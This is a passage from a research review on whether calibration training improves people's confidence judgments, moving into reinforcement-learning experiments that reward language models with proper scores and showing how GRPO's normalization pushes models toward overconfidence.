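The trained group had a significantly better calibration term than either of the others, and it claimed certainty less than half as often as the untrained group. But it was no better than the untrained group at adjusting its confidence to the difficulty of the questions. The last column gives the rise in average confidence from hard questions to easy ones, divided by the rise in the share right, so someone who adjusted fully would score 1. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff sorted the questions without looking at anyone's answers. They used the ratio between the two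 populations, distances or ages in each question, on the assumption that close numbers are harder to tell apart. People got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones, but the trained group's average confidence rose by only about a third of that difference.

This made Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubt their own result. They estimated that the trained people would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got 63% right. For the untrained people, the figure was 78%. People got 68% right on the actual test, which made it about as hard as the training questions. The trained group may have been lucky that the test was this difficult.

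These results suggest that people had learned to lower their confidence across the board. Such a correction takes only one lesson, which would explain why ten more sessions added so little. It also works only as long as the questions stay about as hard as before. The experts seem to have made a correction of the same kind from reading the research, and they overdid it. All eight were underconfident. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of the research company where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked, calls the experts' change "a technical correction" and argues that greater sensitivity would require people to think differently, not just to produce different numbers. (It also describes the experts as no more sensitive than untrained people, which is hard to square with the 0.60 in the table.)

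### Why feedback needs many answers

Perceptronics' report also warns that small samples give people unreliable feedback. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person gives 20 answers at a confidence of 0.8. On average 16 of them will be right, but the share right will vary from one set of 20 to the next, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09

If a person gives 20 answers at 0.8 confidence and their true rate of being right is 80%, any score from 62% to 98% lies within two standard errors of that rate. A score of 14 out of 20 would put their point visibly below the diagonal on a calibration graph, and a conscientious learner might start saying 0.7 when 0.8 was correct.

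Even after a session of 200 questions, the individual points on the graph are uncertain. If the answers spread evenly over the six levels from 0.5 to 1.0, each point rests on about 33 answers, and the standard error at 0.8 is still 0.07. Overall overconfidence is easier to measure because every answer counts towards it. For someone who gets about 70% right, the standard error is roughly 0.10 after 20 answers, 0.06 after 55, 0.04 after 110 and 0.03 after 200. An overconfidence of 0.10 is therefore about one standard error after 20 questions and about three after 200. From the first round of feedback in the 11-session experiment, people could learn reliably that they were too confident overall, but much less about whether their particular mistake was at 0.7 or at 0.9.

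### Calibration and discrimination respond to different lessons

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared four kinds of feedback. Participants forecast the results of football games in four sessions of 55 forecasts each, and received feedback before the second, third and fourth sessions. Some learned only how the games had turned out. Others received feedback on their calibration, on their discrimination, or on the components of the Brier score in Yates's alternative breakdown.

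Only the calibration feedback helped much. It improved calibration and reduced the tendency to state probabilities that were too high, and the improvement came all at once between the second and third sessions. The first round of feedback, based on 55 forecasts, had not been enough. That fits the arithmetic above, though the participants may also have needed to see the feedback twice to absorb it. Feedback on discrimination had very little effect, about the same as showing people only the results. Benson and Önkal concluded that people need more than to understand what discrimination is and be told how well they are doing at it.

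Such a report shows people that their forecasts for games the team won were too similar to their forecasts for games it lost. It doesn't show them which facts about the teams would help them tell wins from losses, and they need to know more about football to work that out.

Stone and Opel tested this reasoning by teaching some people about their confidence and others about the subject. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods in art history. If the students had instead picked a period and rated their confidence in it, someone who always said 75% would appear to have no discrimination, even if their choices sorted the paintings fairly well. Asking about a fixed event avoids this problem and keeps outcome variability the same for everyone, however much they learn.

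The experiment used 200 slides chosen from a trial run with 50 other students. On average, 60% of those students had placed the 100 hard slides in the correct period, and 80% had done so for the 100 easy ones. Each student in the main experiment saw 100 slides, half of them hard, then spent 45 minutes on training or an unrelated task, then saw the other 100. The 29 students in the performance feedback group each received their own calibration graph and two to five minutes of advice, which stressed avoiding extreme probabilities where appropriate. Another 30 students heard a half-hour lecture on the characteristics of each period and practised on 20 slides. The remaining 25 did the unrelated task.

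| Group | Overconfidence, hard slides | Discrimination, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Discrimination, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 0.188 → 0.106 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.042 → −0.022 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Art lecture | 0.176 → 0.184 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.041 → 0.112 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| No feedback | 0.188 → 0.168 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.049 → 0.023 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

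Performance feedback nearly halved overconfidence on the hard slides and barely changed discrimination. On the easy slides, the same students became slightly underconfident. Students in the other two groups chose probabilities of 0 and 1 more often than any others, and those probabilities were generally the worst calibrated. The performance feedback group rarely used them after training and mostly stayed between 0.3 and 0.7. This again looks like a general shift towards caution, which is close to what the experimenter had just advised.

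The lecture had the opposite effect. It raised the share of hard slides that students placed correctly from 57% to 71%, and discrimination also improved. But average confidence on those slides rose from about 75% to about 90%, so the students were as overconfident as before. On the easy slides they became much more overconfident. But in the older handwriting experiment, overconfidence fell when people learned to tell European from American samples. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture presented its rules as more dependable than they were, whereas the handwriting learners had to work out their own. They consider the students' mistake reasonable, because the students knew they had learned something but could not tell how much.

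There is therefore good evidence that calibration and discrimination are separate skills, but the evidence that feedback improved calibration is weaker than the table suggests, because the control group also improved a little. Relative to the control group, the feedback group's drop in overconfidence was barely significant on hard slides (p = 0.05) and not significant on easy slides (p = 0.21). The calibration term, which counts errors in both directions at every confidence level, fell from 0.095 to 0.067 on hard slides in the feedback group and barely changed in the control group, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The feedback group's mean Brier score did not improve significantly more than the control group's either. Stone and Opel preferred overconfidence as their main measure, partly because random errors of other kinds dilute the calibration term. That is a fair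 point about statistical power, but a group's average overconfidence can fall to zero if people are too confident on some questions and too cautious on others.

In their work on witness confidence, Bornstein and Zickafoose told people that they were overconfident. Average confidence fell, but neither calibration nor discrimination improved.

If feedback on confidence provides only a general correction, any further improvement must come from thinking harder about each question. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people list reasons for and against each answer before choosing one, on the theory that people otherwise look mainly for evidence that supports their choice. Pulford and Colman report that overconfidence fell when people listed every reason they could think of, but not when they gave only one supporting reason or one reason on each side. A later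 forecasting experiment found no such benefit.

### A study that found the reverse

Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988), in *Performance feedback improves the resolution of confidence judgments*, gave people general-knowledge tests over four weeks. One group received a detailed statistical breakdown of its results on a similar test from the week before, and the other received no feedback. The feedback had no significant effect on calibration or overconfidence, but it improved discrimination.

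A difference in method between this study and the others could explain this. Participants wrote their own answers instead of choosing from two, and the analysis dropped the questions they left blank, which were more than a third of the total, so few judgments remained per person. Sharp and colleagues suggested that people who expected to see their results might have used a wider range of confidence values, and Stone and Opel base their reply on this suggestion. Using more values raises the discrimination score even when a person's confidence carries no information.

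The size of this effect follows from Murphy's formula. If someone gives N answers at K different confidence levels, and the share of right answers, a, is the same at every level apart from chance variation, chance alone produces an average discrimination score of (K − 1) × a(1 − a) / N. With 40 answers and 60% of them right, that comes to 0.024 for five levels and 0.054 for ten. The difference of 0.03 is nearly as large as the gain from the art lecture, so the objection is serious for a study with few judgments.

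But this objection depends on people having used more confidence levels after feedback, and Benson and Önkal observed the opposite. Their participants switched from two-digit probabilities to one-digit ones, and those who received feedback on calibration or discrimination also used fewer different values. The objection doesn't explain why calibration stayed the same either, although a small number of judgments would make an improvement hard to detect. The disagreement matters because this study, in which people wrote answers and gave their confidence in each one, is the closest of these experiments to the task that researchers set language models.

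Baranski and Petrusic found the same reversed pattern when people made difficult perceptual comparisons and learned after each one whether they had been right. Their discrimination improved, but their calibration did not. This may be because a perceptual task repeats much the same judgment, so people can learn what a mistake feels like, whereas each quiz question draws on a different piece of knowledge.

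### When people disregard their results

Simple formulas often make better predictions than people do, yet doctors and auditors seldom use them. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) suspected that overconfidence was the reason. To test this, they had to reduce overconfidence through calibration training, which took them three experiments.

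In each experiment, participants played a lawyer assessing potential jurors. They saw five facts about a real survey respondent, such as age and how often the person attended religious services. They judged whether that person would allow the terminally ill to end their own lives, and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Some could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, and these participants knew the equation had been right 77% of the time for an earlier group.

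In the first experiment, some of the 114 students learned after each of 120 judgments whether they had been right. On the next 60 judgments, which they made without the equation, their overconfidence was 0.13, not significantly different from the 0.15 of students who had received no feedback.

The second experiment, with 148 paid participants, added a bar chart that some of them saw after the first 120 judgments. It showed their average confidence beside the percentage they had got right, with an explanation of what a gap between the bars meant. They had to state whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Their overconfidence afterwards was 0.06, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for those who saw no chart, and again the difference could have been chance. This surprised Sieck and Arkes, given the earlier success with 200 questions and a talk. They suspected that people had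 dismissed the results as a run of tricky cases or had forgotten them by the time they returned to the task. The participants also had less to correct than those in the first experiment, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

In the third experiment, Sieck and Arkes made the feedback harder to ignore. Participants saw the bar chart and then had to enter from memory their average confidence, the percentage they got right, and the direction and size of the adjustment they needed. They could look at the chart again but could not continue until every entry was correct. This time overconfidence was 0.06 in the feedback group and 0.10 in the other group.

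Average confidence, however, was 0.74 in both groups. The gap between confidence and accuracy had narrowed because the feedback group was right 68% of the time instead of 64%. Those participants looked at the equation on 68% of the cases, against 48% for the others, and agreed with it more often. In a smaller check without the equation, the same feedback lowered average confidence from 0.746 to 0.711 and left accuracy about the same. This was a modest adjustment, since participants were right less than 60% of the time and remained overconfident by about 0.13. The third experiment is nonetheless a rare case in which calibration feedback improved people's answers. It did so without teaching them anything about jurors, by leading them to rely more on the equation, which was more accurate than their own judgment.

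The contrast with the 11-session experiment probably has more to do with how much effort goes into delivering feedback than with whether feedback works. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff discussed each person's results with them, and Stone and Opel asked students to repeat the advice they had been given and gave another lesson to those who could not. A chart on a screen with one question beneath it requires much less attention.

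### Hearing only whether each answer was right

Outcome feedback typically fails, as it did in Sieck and Arkes's first experiment. Pulford and Colman gave 150 students 20 questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit and, in half the groups, read out the correct answer after each one. Each group had questions of a single difficulty (hard, medium or easy), so a run of results should have been informative. The feedback still had no significant effect. With 20 questions, the standard error on a person's accuracy is about 0.1. Average overconfidence in the hard groups was 0.075, so the students had little chance of noticing their overconfidence. Single results can also mislead, as the first section explained.

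Outcome feedback can reduce overconfidence when it shows people that they are doing worse than they thought. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues that began with five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. People who then saw the right answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while people who did not see them stayed overconfident. In another experiment, on vocabulary, outcome feedback made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing well. *Context, Feedback, and the Calibration and Resolution of Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, by Petrusic and Baranski (1997), reports that feedback after each judgment improved calibration when most of the judgments were hard and worsened it when most were easy. Stone and Opel infer that outcome feedback helps to the extent that it serves as performance feedback,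 giving people an accurate idea of how well they are doing overall.

A more recent success fits this account. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, told people the actual level of inflation after they had forecast it. Overconfidence fell and stayed lower after the feedback stopped, which suggests that people had learned something and were not just being careful while someone checked. The actual figure shows people how far off their forecast was and in which direction, which is much more information than they would get from being told only that they were wrong.

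### What the score itself adds

Most of these experiments cannot show whether a proper score contributed to the result, although such scores are supposed to improve calibration by rewarding honesty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people the score, the graph and the talk together. Sieck and Arkes reduced confidence in their third experiment without showing anyone a proper score. Stone and Opel offered every group $20 prizes for the three students with the best overall accuracy, and the control group remained overconfident by 0.168 on the hard slides. Any improvement in the feedback group relative to the control group must have come from the graph and the advice.

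Explanation alone does not seem to improve calibration, and people apparently have to see their own results. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, compared brief and lengthy instructions on a test of 200 questions. The lengthy version explained in detail how the researchers would measure calibration, but according to Perceptronics' report it had no effect on any aspect of performance. The report's review of other work found that warning people about overconfidence does not help either.

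*Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting* (Fischer, 1982) came closest to testing the effect of the score by itself. Participants forecast the first-year college grades of 40 students from their gender, school grades and admission test scores. Fischer tested whether payments and feedback based on a log score with a limited penalty would improve the forecasts. The results were mixed, and outcome feedback after each forecast had no effect. With only 40 forecasts, participants would have had trouble distinguishing systematic errors from bad luck under any scoring rule.

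Part of the trouble may be that the standard scores are confusing. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes an app in which people practise on thousands of questions and see points after each one. Greenberg, who developed the app, based his recommendations for designing scores on how users reacted to different versions, not on a controlled comparison of how fast they learned. Users expected to gain points when they were right, lose points when they were wrong, and get none for a pure guess. With the Brier score, zero is best and larger errors give higher scores. A common variant in which higher is better gives half a point for answering 50–50 on a two-option question, and a positive score to anyone who gave the right answer a probability above about 0.29. Under the log score, one confident mistake can wipe out all the points a beginner has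 earned. Greenberg speculates that a few such losses could make people afraid of high confidence even when it is justified.

His remedy is to take a proper score and subtract what a pure guess would have earned, separately for right and wrong answers. Write S(q, 1) for the score of a right answer with confidence q and S(q, 0) for that of a wrong one. If r is the confidence of a pure guess, m the highest confidence that the app allows and M the most points on offer, a right answer earns

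M × [S(q, 1) − S(r, 1)] / [S(m, 1) − S(r, 1)]

and a wrong answer earns the same expression with S(q, 0) − S(r, 0) on top. The amounts subtracted do not depend on the stated confidence, so the rule remains proper. With the Brier score, two options and a maximum of ten points, a right answer earns 10 − 40(1 − q)² and a wrong one 10 − 40q². The last column of the table applies this to the person from the first section who gets seven questions right out of ten.

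| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Total for seven right and three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | −9.6 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | −22.4 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 10 | −30 | −20 |

Someone who knows a fair amount but says 0.9 throughout ends up with zero points, the same as someone who professes complete ignorance. That makes the penalty for overconfidence much easier to see than the difference between Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.21. But the penalty shows only in the total, and the poor record of feedback on single answers casts some doubt on Greenberg's hope that instant points will speed up learning.

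When people write their own answers, a pure guess is almost never right, so r can be set to 0. With the Brier score and a maximum of one point, a right answer then scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². Damani and colleagues used the same amounts in their combined reward for training a language model. Greenberg wanted beginners never to lose points for being right, and this requirement also removes the incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose.

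## Whether calibration training in people carries over to other tasks

People who practise on trivia usually want better judgment about something else, such as whether a diagnosis is right or a project will finish on time. Psychologists call improvement on untrained tasks transfer, and it is harder to achieve the more the new task differs from the practice. The easiest test uses new questions of the same kind. A harder test changes the subject, for instance from general knowledge to engineering. An even harder test changes the form of judgment, as when someone who has learned to put a probability on a chosen answer must instead give a range for an unknown number.

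When overconfidence falls on a new task after training, people may have become better judges of what they know, or they may just have got used to stating lower numbers. Either change can improve calibration on tasks where people start out overconfident, but the habit of stating lower numbers makes calibration worse on tasks where they don't.

### New questions and new subjects

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained participants improved on new questions of the kind they had practised. A much larger attempt to get this result without a trainer failed. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who chose the more populous of two cities and stated their confidence. One group learned whether each choice was right. Another also saw points after each choice, under a version of Greenberg's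 scoring rule based on the log score, and learned after each block of questions how over- or underconfident they had been overall. Neither group's calibration improved. Martin and Mandel point out that the methods known to work usually involve intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. Their result also counts against the hope that a more intuitive proper score would be enough to improve calibration.

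*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1961 experiment in which Adams and Adams trained people on a series of tasks. The participants' calibration also improved on a separate, untrained task, but by less than on the trained tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later found more mixed results on other tasks.

Babadimas and colleagues wanted to know whether an oil company could give all its engineers and geologists the same general course instead of a separate one for each speciality. They recruited 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum school in Adelaide and asked them for ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right number. The general questions covered facts such as how many countries the Nile crosses, and the specialist ones covered facts such as how much stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal.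 After 30 general questions, 25 of the participants received a document with their own calibration curve, a plot of their ranges against the true answers, and advice on improving. Everyone then answered 20 more general questions and 20 on petroleum engineering.

Before the feedback, the trained group's ranges contained the truth 42% of the time. Afterwards they did so about 60% of the time on general questions and 50% on petroleum questions. The untrained group's ranges contained the truth about half the time on every test, including the petroleum questions, so comparing the two groups shows no transfer. The trained group's improvement from its slightly lower starting point suggests that nearly half of the gain transferred, but this before-and-after comparison is less reliable because it doesn't allow for differences in difficulty between the tests. Babadimas and colleagues conclude that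 any transfer was incomplete, and suggest that participants failed to recognise that a lesson learned on trivia also applied to their own field. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. They also moved two people who had failed a quiz on the feedback into the untrained group, so the groups differed in more than their training.

Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) found a more hopeful result in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. In their tournament, 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football over 11 weeks. The training was generic, had no human instructor and took less than 30 minutes. Its more challenging version modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and the Brier score.

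The evidence for this rests on coarsened exact matching. An analyst sorts people into broad bands on recorded characteristics, such as age or past grades, and compares trained people with untrained people in the same combination of bands. The analyst excludes anyone without a counterpart. Matching can therefore show that differences in the recorded characteristics don't explain the result, but it can't account for unrecorded differences, such as how seriously a student took the tournament. It also can't show what the students learned, because in an overconfident group a general drop in confidence could produce all three improvements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

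### From choosing an answer to giving a range

When people give ranges instead of probabilities, the confidence level is fixed in advance at, say, 90%, and they choose the width. Overconfidence is then 0.90 minus the share of ranges that contain the truth, and people can reduce it by giving wider ranges. This measure is easy to game. Someone who gives nine extremely wide ranges and one extremely narrow one will be right nine times in ten, and so perfectly calibrated, but the ranges will convey no useful information. Greenberg devised two scoring rules for ranges, but the training studies described here counted only how many ranges contained the truth.

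Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course from Hubbard Decision Research, with no untrained group for comparison. About a week before the course, and typically one day after it, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions comparing the populations of two cities, with a confidence from 50% to 100%, and gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities. The course used general-knowledge questions of both forms, so the tests changed the subject but not the form of judgment.

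The course teaches several techniques. In the equivalent bet test, people imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel whose chance of paying $1,000 equals their stated confidence. They should raise their confidence if they prefer to bet on their answer and lower it if they prefer the wheel. In a "premortem", they assume that their answer is wrong and explain why. They also take six practice tests with feedback, with 100 questions of each form in total.

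Across both tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.19, and average overconfidence fell from 0.21 to 0.01. The 0.01 is an average of two opposite errors, so it makes the analysts look better calibrated than they were. The table shows each task separately, with the size of each change in standard deviations.

| | Ranges | True-or-false choices |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, averaged over the tests before and after | +0.34 | −0.12 |
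| Change in overconfidence after the course | Fell (1.17) | Fell further below zero (0.37) |
| Change in the gap between confidence and accuracy | Shrank (1.05) | Grew, but not significantly (0.22) |

The course reduced the analysts' overconfidence in their ranges but increased their underconfidence in their choices. These averages also imply that the ranges remained too narrow. Underconfidence on the choices was above 0.12 after the course, and the errors on the two tasks nearly cancelled out, so overconfidence on the ranges must have been about 0.14 or more. The analysts' 90% ranges therefore contained the truth at most about 76% of the time.

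Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence in general and did not make analysts better at monitoring their own knowledge, since better monitoring should have raised confidence where it was too low. They admit that they found this by luck. They had tested both ranges and choices because the course included both, and had expected overconfidence on each. The course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only ranges, and harmful if they had tested only choices.

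The course's content makes this outcome less surprising. It warns trainees that they are probably overconfident, and its tables of results show two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. A premortem gives people reasons to doubt an answer whether or not they already doubt it enough. The feedback on choices was also unreliable. It told trainees they were not yet calibrated if their number of right answers out of 20 differed by more than two from the number their confidence implied. A perfectly calibrated person who said 80% every time would fail that check about one time in six.

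Kelly and Mandel also cite the lack of correlation between people's gains on the two tasks (−0.06 for the gap between confidence and accuracy, and −0.10 for overconfidence). They argue that a real improvement in self-monitoring should have shown up on both tasks in the same people. But a general drop in confidence would also produce a correlation, because the people who became most cautious about their ranges should also have become most cautious about their choices. Noise is a more likely explanation for the missing correlation. When someone has an 80% chance of being right on each of 20 questions, luck alone gives the difference between their scores on two such tests a standard error of about 0.13. The case for a general drop therefore depends on the opposite effects on the two tasks, not on the missing correlation.

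The study had no untrained group, so something other than the course might also have changed the analysts' answers between the two tests. Repetition alone seems unlikely to have changed the ranges so much, but the change in the choices was much smaller. The share of right choices fell from 80% to 76%, a drop that was not quite significant. Underconfidence grew despite this drop, so average confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points.

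Kelly and Mandel cite earlier work by Mandel and Barnes, who examined more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts and found them underconfident. A forecast is more like a true-or-false choice than a range, so any extra caution these analysts learned from the course could harm their own work.

### The dispute over perception tasks

Experiments on perception can separate the two explanations more cleanly, because a computer can keep adjusting the difficulty so that everyone gets about the same share of answers right. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, used this method with 61 people over ten online sessions. Participants judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In the eight training sessions, 29 participants earned points according to one minus the Brier score,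 and the other 32 earned points for coping with harder images. Before and after training, everyone took tests on the brightness task and on a memory task they had not practised.

The Brier-type score improved in the group that trained on it and worsened slightly in the other group. The improvement was about as large for the memory task as for the brightness task, and a statistical comparison favoured equal improvement by about ten to one. This is the best published evidence for broad transfer, and the training used a proper score.

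But the training had raised confidence, and the rise came in the first training session. The scoring may explain this. Carpenter and colleagues converted the four ratings into probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, although anyone choosing between two images has at least an even chance of being right. Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, noticed this and repeated the training with ratings that ran from 1/2 to 1. The table shows the average score for someone who is right 75% of the time and always gives the same rating.

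| Rating | Probability in the original | Average score | Probability in the repeat | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 (low) | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 3 (high) | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 4 (very high) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the original version, a person could raise their score from 0.64 to 0.81 by always saying 3 instead of always saying 2. The same change would raise the score on any other task of similar difficulty, including memory. People who had only learned how the experimenters interpreted the scale would therefore be expected to improve equally on both tasks.

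Carpenter and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also measured metacognitive efficiency, which is discrimination relative to how well the person performs the task. Efficiency rose in the trained group, and their simulations showed that raising everyone's confidence would have lowered it. However, their evidence on whether this gain carried over to the memory task was inconclusive.

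Rouy and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that efficiency jumped between the first test and the first training session. They found no significant gain relative to the control group from the first training session to the last, although the evidence against a gradual gain was weak. They suspected that the jump came from the scale and from the rewards, since good confidence ratings earned money in the training sessions but not in the first test. They repeated the experiment with the corrected scale and with rewards in every session. Efficiency did not improve, and the data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one.

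That result is not decisive. It rests on 18 people, and Rouy and colleagues compared them with the control group from the original experiment instead of recruiting a new one. The 18 people also began with somewhat higher efficiency, so they may have had little room to improve. Still, the original claim now lacks support for its most important point, that people learned to tell their right answers from their wrong ones and could do so on a new task.

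Two larger experiments support the same conclusion. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, tested 518 people in total on a perceptual task and told about half of them after every judgment whether they had been right. This feedback improved calibration, but even after seven days it had not improved people's ability to see the difference they were judging or to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Baranski and Petrusic had found the reverse with similar feedback, but the much larger sample deserves more weight on this question. However, the two experiments tested outcome feedback rather than a score for confidence, so they do not directly repeat Carpenter and colleagues' work.

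A general shift in confidence, by contrast, does seem to spread from one task to another. In an experiment in *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* (2024), participants did a task with either letters or coloured dots and received feedback skewed to make them more or less confident. For those who then switched to the other task, the change in confidence carried over, while their accuracy stayed the same. In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* (2025), mostly positive or mostly negative feedback greatly raised or lowered people's estimates of their overall performance, again without changing their performance. Since misleading feedback can shift confidence across tasks, such a shift is not by itself evidence of better self-knowledge.

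### Training on hard questions and testing on easy ones

Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) warned in *Categorical Confidence* that feedback might lead people to lower their stated confidence mechanically, and that people who had learned on a hard task that they were overconfident might become badly underconfident on an easy one.

One study tested a method meant to improve people's sense of what they knew without hinting at whether to raise or lower their probabilities. In it, 175 people answered 50 questions, sorted them into three to six piles by confidence, and only then put a probability on each pile. Sorting made people compare their knowledge of different questions, but their results looked just like those of people who had stated probabilities in the ordinary way. They were still wrong on about 20% of the answers they called certain. Because the method was neutral, its failure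 adds to the suspicion that successful methods work by telling people to be less confident.

Kelly and Mandel propose testing whether calibration training carries over by training people on hard questions and then giving them easy ones. Suppose that before training, people get 60% of the hard questions right but state 75% confidence on average, and get 85% of the easy ones right but state 80%. After training on only the hard questions, their average confidence on the easy ones should depend on what they have learned.

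| | Share right | Before training | After a general cut of 0.15 | After better self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Easy questions | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The two explanations predict the same result on the hard questions, so a test that resembles the training cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ by 0.20 on the easy questions. Confidence on the easy questions could also stay at 0.80, which would mean that people had not applied the training to them.

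The test would be more convincing if an untrained group answered the same questions, to show how much confidence changes without training. The easy questions should be mixed with hard ones, because people given only easy questions may raise their confidence across the whole set without judging any single answer better. Another group should train on easy questions and then answer hard ones. If these people learned only to add 0.05 to every confidence rating, they would state 0.80 on the hard questions and be overconfident by 0.20. The investigators should also report discrimination among questions of similar difficulty, which these averages don't measure.

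Existing experiments come close to this test, and their results mostly favour a general cut in confidence. Stone and Opel's students became slightly underconfident on easy slides after feedback on a mixture of hard and easy ones. Kelly and Mandel's analysts did one task on which they were overconfident and another on which they were underconfident, but the tasks also differed in form.

Feedback can also raise confidence that is too low. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), people predicted what percentage they would get right on a memory task. After each practice trial, one group saw their prediction beside the actual result, with a message stating whether they had under- or overestimated their memory. The participants began underconfident, and the feedback helped to reduce this. But the feedback was about the task they were doing, and a correction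 in either direction could still be wrong for the next task.

### Months after training

Few of these experiments tested people long after training. Kelly and Mandel gave most of their analysts the second test within five days of the course. Babadimas and colleagues had some evidence on longer periods, because 31 of their 54 participants had taken an earlier course that taught calibration. These 31 were no better calibrated than the others at the start, and they improved no more after the new feedback. The comparison is rough because participants were not randomly assigned to the earlier course, but it suggests that a course without continued practice has little lasting effect.

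Outside forecasting tournaments, the main evidence that the effects of training can last for months is a small retest by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which used questions of about the same difficulty as those in the training.

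## Reinforcement learning experiments that reward calibrated confidence

People who trained for calibration seem to have learned mainly to raise or lower their confidence overall. A language model can practise on tens of thousands of questions and get a proper score for every reply, so it has more opportunity to learn which of its answers deserve confidence. This section covers how small models, mostly with three to nine billion weights, performed on the kind of task they trained on.

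### A single update

Suppose a model answers a question and then states its confidence in that same answer four times, as 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. A program scores each statement with the negative of its Brier score, then subtracts the average of the four scores from each. If the result is positive, training makes the model more likely to state that number on similar questions, and if it is negative, less likely.

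| Stated confidence | Push if the answer is right | Push if the answer is wrong | Average push if 60% of such answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| 0.7 | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| 0.3 | −0.28 | +0.32 | −0.04 |

The 60% is the share of correct answers across all the questions that look alike to the model, since any one answer is either right or wrong. Over many questions, the model becomes more likely to state 0.7 or 0.5 and less likely to state the other two values, so its stated confidence moves towards 0.6.

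The procedure can only reward numbers that the model states. If all four statements had been 0.95, every update would have been zero. A model that is almost always certain learns slowly because it rarely produces the lower numbers that would score better.

### How a common shortcut causes overconfidence

The most widely used algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the group's average reward, as above, and then divides by the group's standard deviation so that rewards on different questions have a similar scale. This division can cause serious problems when the reward is a proper score.

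In the example, the standard deviation is 0.18 if the answer is right and 0.27 if it is wrong. Dividing by these figures changes the average pushes to +0.06, +0.27, +0.10 and −0.44. The model becomes more likely to say 0.9, although only 60% of its answers are right. The Brier scores of high confidences differ more when the answer is wrong, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the penalties for overconfidence less than the rewards for confidence.

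The bias gets worse as the stated confidences get closer together. Suppose the model states only 0.65 and 0.75. A right answer pushes 0.75 up by 0.03, and a wrong one pushes it down by 0.07. With 60% of answers right, the average push on 0.75 is −0.01, which correctly favors 0.65. After division, both pushes have size 1, and the average becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. Division keeps only the direction of each push, so confidence keeps rising to the top of the scale whenever more than half the answers are right.

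Bereket and Leskovec observed this outcome in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). They first trained a minimal model on simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes". After training with the division, the model stated the highest permitted probability for every category with a rate above one half and the lowest for every category below it. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division.

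They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy on the yes-or-no predictions was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. These runs used the log score. For the Brier score, Bereket and Leskovec calculated the pushes without training a model and found the same bias.

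The arithmetic is simplest when all the statements in a group share one outcome. If the model writes a new answer each time, a group can contain both right and wrong answers, and the size of the bias depends on the mix. Damani and colleagues left the division out of their training.

### Training the confidence alone

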